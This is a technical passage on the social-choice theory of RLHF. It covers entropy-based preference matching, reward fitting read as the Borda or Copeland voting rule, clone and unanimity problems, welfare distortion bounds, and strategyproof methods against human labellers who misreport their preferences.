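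The left-hand side is the derivative of π · R(π), so integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = − ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

Neither constant affects which policy is best, because C₁ adds the same amount for every policy and C₂/π averages to C₂ times the number of responses. The remaining term, − ln π, averages to the policy's entropy. The developer should therefore maximise expected reward plus entropy, with a weight of one on the entropy. In the two-response example, the best policy then gives response *a* 80% of the time, whatever the reference policy.

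The method failed when Xiao and colleagues first applied it to text. A version of OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token strings, nearly all meaningless, and the entropy term spreads probability over them. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the entropy term only for responses with a probability of at least α under the reference policy, and used the KL penalty for the rest.

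They tested this conditional version on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, small models even in 2024. They measured how far the policy's relative probabilities for a pair of responses diverged from the reward model's. With the best α for each β, this divergence was 13% to 41% lower than with standard RLHF. The abstract's range of 29% to 41% comes from one favourable setting for each model. With Llama at β = 1 and α = 0.3, average response length also rose from 108 to 254 tokens, and measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method is supposed to encourage variety. The thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. A whole response of 100 tokens almost never has a probability that high, so the experiments presumably applied the threshold to single tokens, which the theorem doesn't cover.

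The method matches the probabilities of exact strings, not of opinions. Suppose opinion a has one wording and opinion b has four, each as good as the original b. The weights are 4 for a and 1 for each wording of b, so the policy expresses b half the time, though only 20% of people hold it. With three or more opinions, even the meaning of "the split" is unclear. In the three-group population, A, B and C are the first choices of 40%, 35% and 25% of people, but matching the reward fitted to all pairs gives 35%, 38% and 27%.

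A developer could easily add the matching regulariser to the lower level of *PARL*, which would give that level the unique, smooth solution it lacks, but the resulting policy would no longer match the split in people's preferences. In the 80/20 example, reward plus entropy is the same objective as β = 1 with a uniform reference policy, and the bilevel solution for that case chooses *a* 72% of the time. To keep the 80/20 split, the developer would also have to drop the sampling gradient or change the upper-level objective.

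### Reward fitting as a voting rule

In the three-group population, when the reward model was fitted equally to all pairs, it ranked responses by their average win rate against the others. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the eighteenth-century Borda rule, which favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate.

Developers often record only the majority's choice for each pair. This changes the rule to Copeland's, which scores each response by how many majority contests it wins. In the three-group population, each response wins one contest and loses one, so the reward model learns the same reward for all three.

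The Borda rule is sensitive to clones, meaning near-copies of a response. In the three-group population, B has the highest fitted reward. Adding B′, a paraphrase that people like exactly as much as B, moves A into first place even though nobody's opinion has changed. A's win rates against the other three responses now add up to 1.70, while those of B and B′ add up to 1.60 each. A gains because it usually beats B, and therefore B′ too. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, the paraphrase would make no difference, but language models produce many paraphrases and real preferences may not fit Bradley–Terry.

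Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. Here B and B′ would each get half the usual weight, and B would return to first place. The developer still has to choose how to measure similarity between responses, and that choice can affect the outcome. Exact copies don't change the unpenalised Nash policy, but even a tiny difference between copies can.

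A reward model can also violate unanimity, which requires it to put x above y whenever everyone prefers x to y. The Borda rule satisfies unanimity, but Luise Ge and colleagues proved that a linear reward model can violate it, and Halpern and colleagues report an extension to richer models. In an example that is not from either source, everyone values accuracy, while 60% of people like formality and 40% dislike it just as strongly. Each person's reward for a response is its accuracy score, plus its formality score if they like formality or minus that score if they dislike it. They always choose the response with the higher reward.

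| Response | Formality | Accuracy | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | −0.5 | 0.29 |
| R | 3 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| S | 0 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers S to P, but the model ranks P first because it gives accuracy a weight of −0.19. In every pair that differs in formality, 60% choose the more formal response, whether the difference is 1 or 3. The model therefore fits best when small and large differences in formality produce similar reward gaps. A negative weight on accuracy makes the gaps more similar by raising Q's reward and lowering R's. The comparison between S and P has almost no influence on the fit because the two responses are so similar.

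Both corrections could go into the upper level of a bilevel problem, with the clone weights as part of the likelihood and unanimity as a constraint on the reward model. However, *PARL* draws both responses in a pair from the policy. A response's Borda score then depends on the other responses the policy generates, so the voting rule changes during training. Comparing responses against a fixed set would keep the rule constant but remove part of the feedback loop that *PARL* is meant to capture.

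### How much welfare a method can lose

Comparisons can't always identify the response with the highest average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how far short a method can fall. In its model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(η · [u(x) − u(y)]), where η measures how consistently people choose. At η = 5, someone who rates x at 1 and y at 0 chooses x 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the method's policy, given unlimited data and the population that makes this ratio largest.

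Some loss of average utility is unavoidable. Suppose that 20% of users rate response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% rate a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With η = 5, a wins almost exactly half its comparisons with each other response, and the others tie among themselves. The data therefore don't reveal which response is a, even though its average utility is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08. With many responses, a method can only guess, and it will usually pick one whose average utility is 2.5 times lower than a's.

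In general, no method that gets one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

This is 1.08 for η = 1, 2.53 for η = 5 and 5.00 for η = 10. Nash learning achieves D exactly, and the proof is short. Write U(π) for a policy's average utility. The logistic curve lies between two straight lines, which gives

P(π ≻ π′) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · [ U(π) − U(π′)/D ]

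The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. If π′ is that rival, the left-hand side is at least zero, so the Nash policy's average utility is at least 1/D of that rival's.

RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a limit on KL divergence, its distortion is at most D² and, for large η, at least about η. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially. Suppose η = 10 and 99.97% of users rate a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, while the rest rate b at 1 and the others at 0. Response a wins 73% of its comparisons with b and has over 300 times b's average utility. Both nearly always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because a few users prefer it. If c appears about 22,000 times as often in the data as a or b, the fitted reward is higher for b than for a. When the reference policy almost never gives c and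 the KL limit prevents the trained policy from giving it much more often, RLHF shifts the policy towards b.

This failure happens only when people compare responses that the policy hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy. In the example, comparing the policy's own responses would fix the problem, because nearly all the informative pairs would compare a with b. Data that depend on the policy are the central difficulty in *PARL*, but here they would protect users. Halpern and colleagues list a 2026 reply whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", so the pessimistic reading is in dispute.

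Average utility would be a sound upper-level objective for a bilevel problem, since a policy couldn't raise it by making people's answers predictable. But it is hard to measure. If each annotator makes only one comparison, the developer can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between two strong, opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator reveal the whole mix of preferences. Asking people for the best of three responses can do the same, and the time they take to answer may indicate how strongly they feel. A bilevel formulation with this objective would have to include who made each comparison, which *PARL*'s likelihood doesn't do.

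### Annotators who answer strategically

All these results assume honest answers, but the Borda rule gives people a reason to lie. In the three-group population, the third group ranks C first, A second and B last, and the fitted reward model puts B first. If slightly more than 5% of the population, all from this group, falsely claim to prefer A to C, A overtakes B, so they get their second choice instead of their last.

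*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) treats labellers as players in a game. There are k labellers, and labeller i has a linear reward with weights θᵢ. Each compares n fixed pairs and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, but may answer as if their weights were something other than θᵢ. The developer wants to maximise the labellers' average reward. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

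Their simplest example has two labellers and two responses. Labeller 1 cares only about feature 1 and labeller 2 only about feature 2, each with a weight of 1. Response a has features (½, ½) and response b has (¾, 0). With honest answers, a has the higher total reward, 1 against ¾, and labeller 1 gets ½ of that. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike feature 2 by reporting a weight of −1 on it, the reported totals become ½ for a and ¾ for b. The method then chooses b, which gives labeller 1 a reward of ¾.

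One liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten honest labellers each get a reward of about 0.1 from response a and nothing from b, while an eleventh gets 0.01 from b and nothing from a. Response b has a large amount of a feature that nobody cares about. The eleventh labeller pretends to value that feature as strongly as the method allows, which raises the reported reward for b to about 1, just above the total for a. The developer chooses b, and the true total falls from about 1 to 0.01. The ratio between these two totals grows without limit as the liar's true reward from b approaches zero.

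In the example, one exaggerated preference can outweigh ten mild ones because the method fits a separate reward to each labeller and adds the rewards up. A standard reward model pools everyone's answers, so if 100 labellers each compare a and b once, one of them can move an 80% preference only to 79% or 81%. A labeller who supplies a large share of the data would have more influence.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best average reward. Their proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. Each candidate becomes a response, and each voter becomes a labeller who gives 1 to their favourite, slightly less than 1 to their next choice, and almost nothing to the rest. A strategyproof RLHF method would then be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof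 rule with at least three possible winners must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always decides. If ten labellers have ten different favourites but all give 0.99 to the same second choice, a dictatorship produces an average reward of about 0.1, while the shared second choice would have produced 0.99. A version of the theorem for random rules extends the result to policies that randomise.

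The price is so high partly because the theorem allows any pattern of preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues then add an assumption, that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps:

1. Fit a separate reward to each labeller's answers, with a confidence set around it.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights instead of the average.
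3. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward over all the medians that the confidence sets allow.

In the example with eleven labellers, ten give the irrelevant feature a weight of zero, so the median is zero however much the liar exaggerates. More generally, when the policy can set features independently, only the sign of each median matters. If the median is negative and a labeller's own weight is positive, reporting a larger positive weight doesn't change the median. Honesty is therefore always optimal if the reported weights are known exactly. With finite data, the gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n) times a coverage term, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features. The coverage term has to include every policy, not just the best one, because a lie could steer training toward any of them.

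The bound on lost reward has a term that shrinks like √(d/k) and another that grows like k√(d/n). Quadrupling the number of labellers, k, would halve the first term, but halving the second as well would take 64 times as many comparisons from each labeller. The first term also relies on a lemma that the median approaches the average as labellers are added, which is false for skewed preferences. Suppose there is one feature, which the policy can set anywhere from −1 to 1. If 60% of labellers give it a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the average weight is 0.34 and the best setting is 1. The median is −0.1, so the algorithm sets the feature to −1 however many labellers there are. Convergence to the best policy therefore needs an extra assumption, such as symmetric preferences. The median limits the effect of exaggeration because it gives no extra weight to strong preferences, including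 sincere ones.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) characterises strategyproof rules directly, without estimating preferences. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preference. With two responses, this rule reproduces the 80/20 split, so matching also leaves nobody able to gain by lying, an advantage Xiao and colleagues didn't claim for it.

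Of these results, those on strategic annotators would change a bilevel formulation the most. In *PARL*, people's choice probabilities don't depend on the reward parameters, but if annotators choose their answers to influence the resulting policy, those probabilities depend on the whole training procedure. The problem then needs a third level, at which each annotator picks the answers that serve them best given what the others do. A developer could avoid this level by replacing the likelihood with the median rule, but the median isn't differentiable where the middle labeller changes. The median rule's guarantee also assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance. In an iterative loop, a false answer changes the policy and therefore the pairs that everyone sees next, so an annotator who lies has another way to influence the result.
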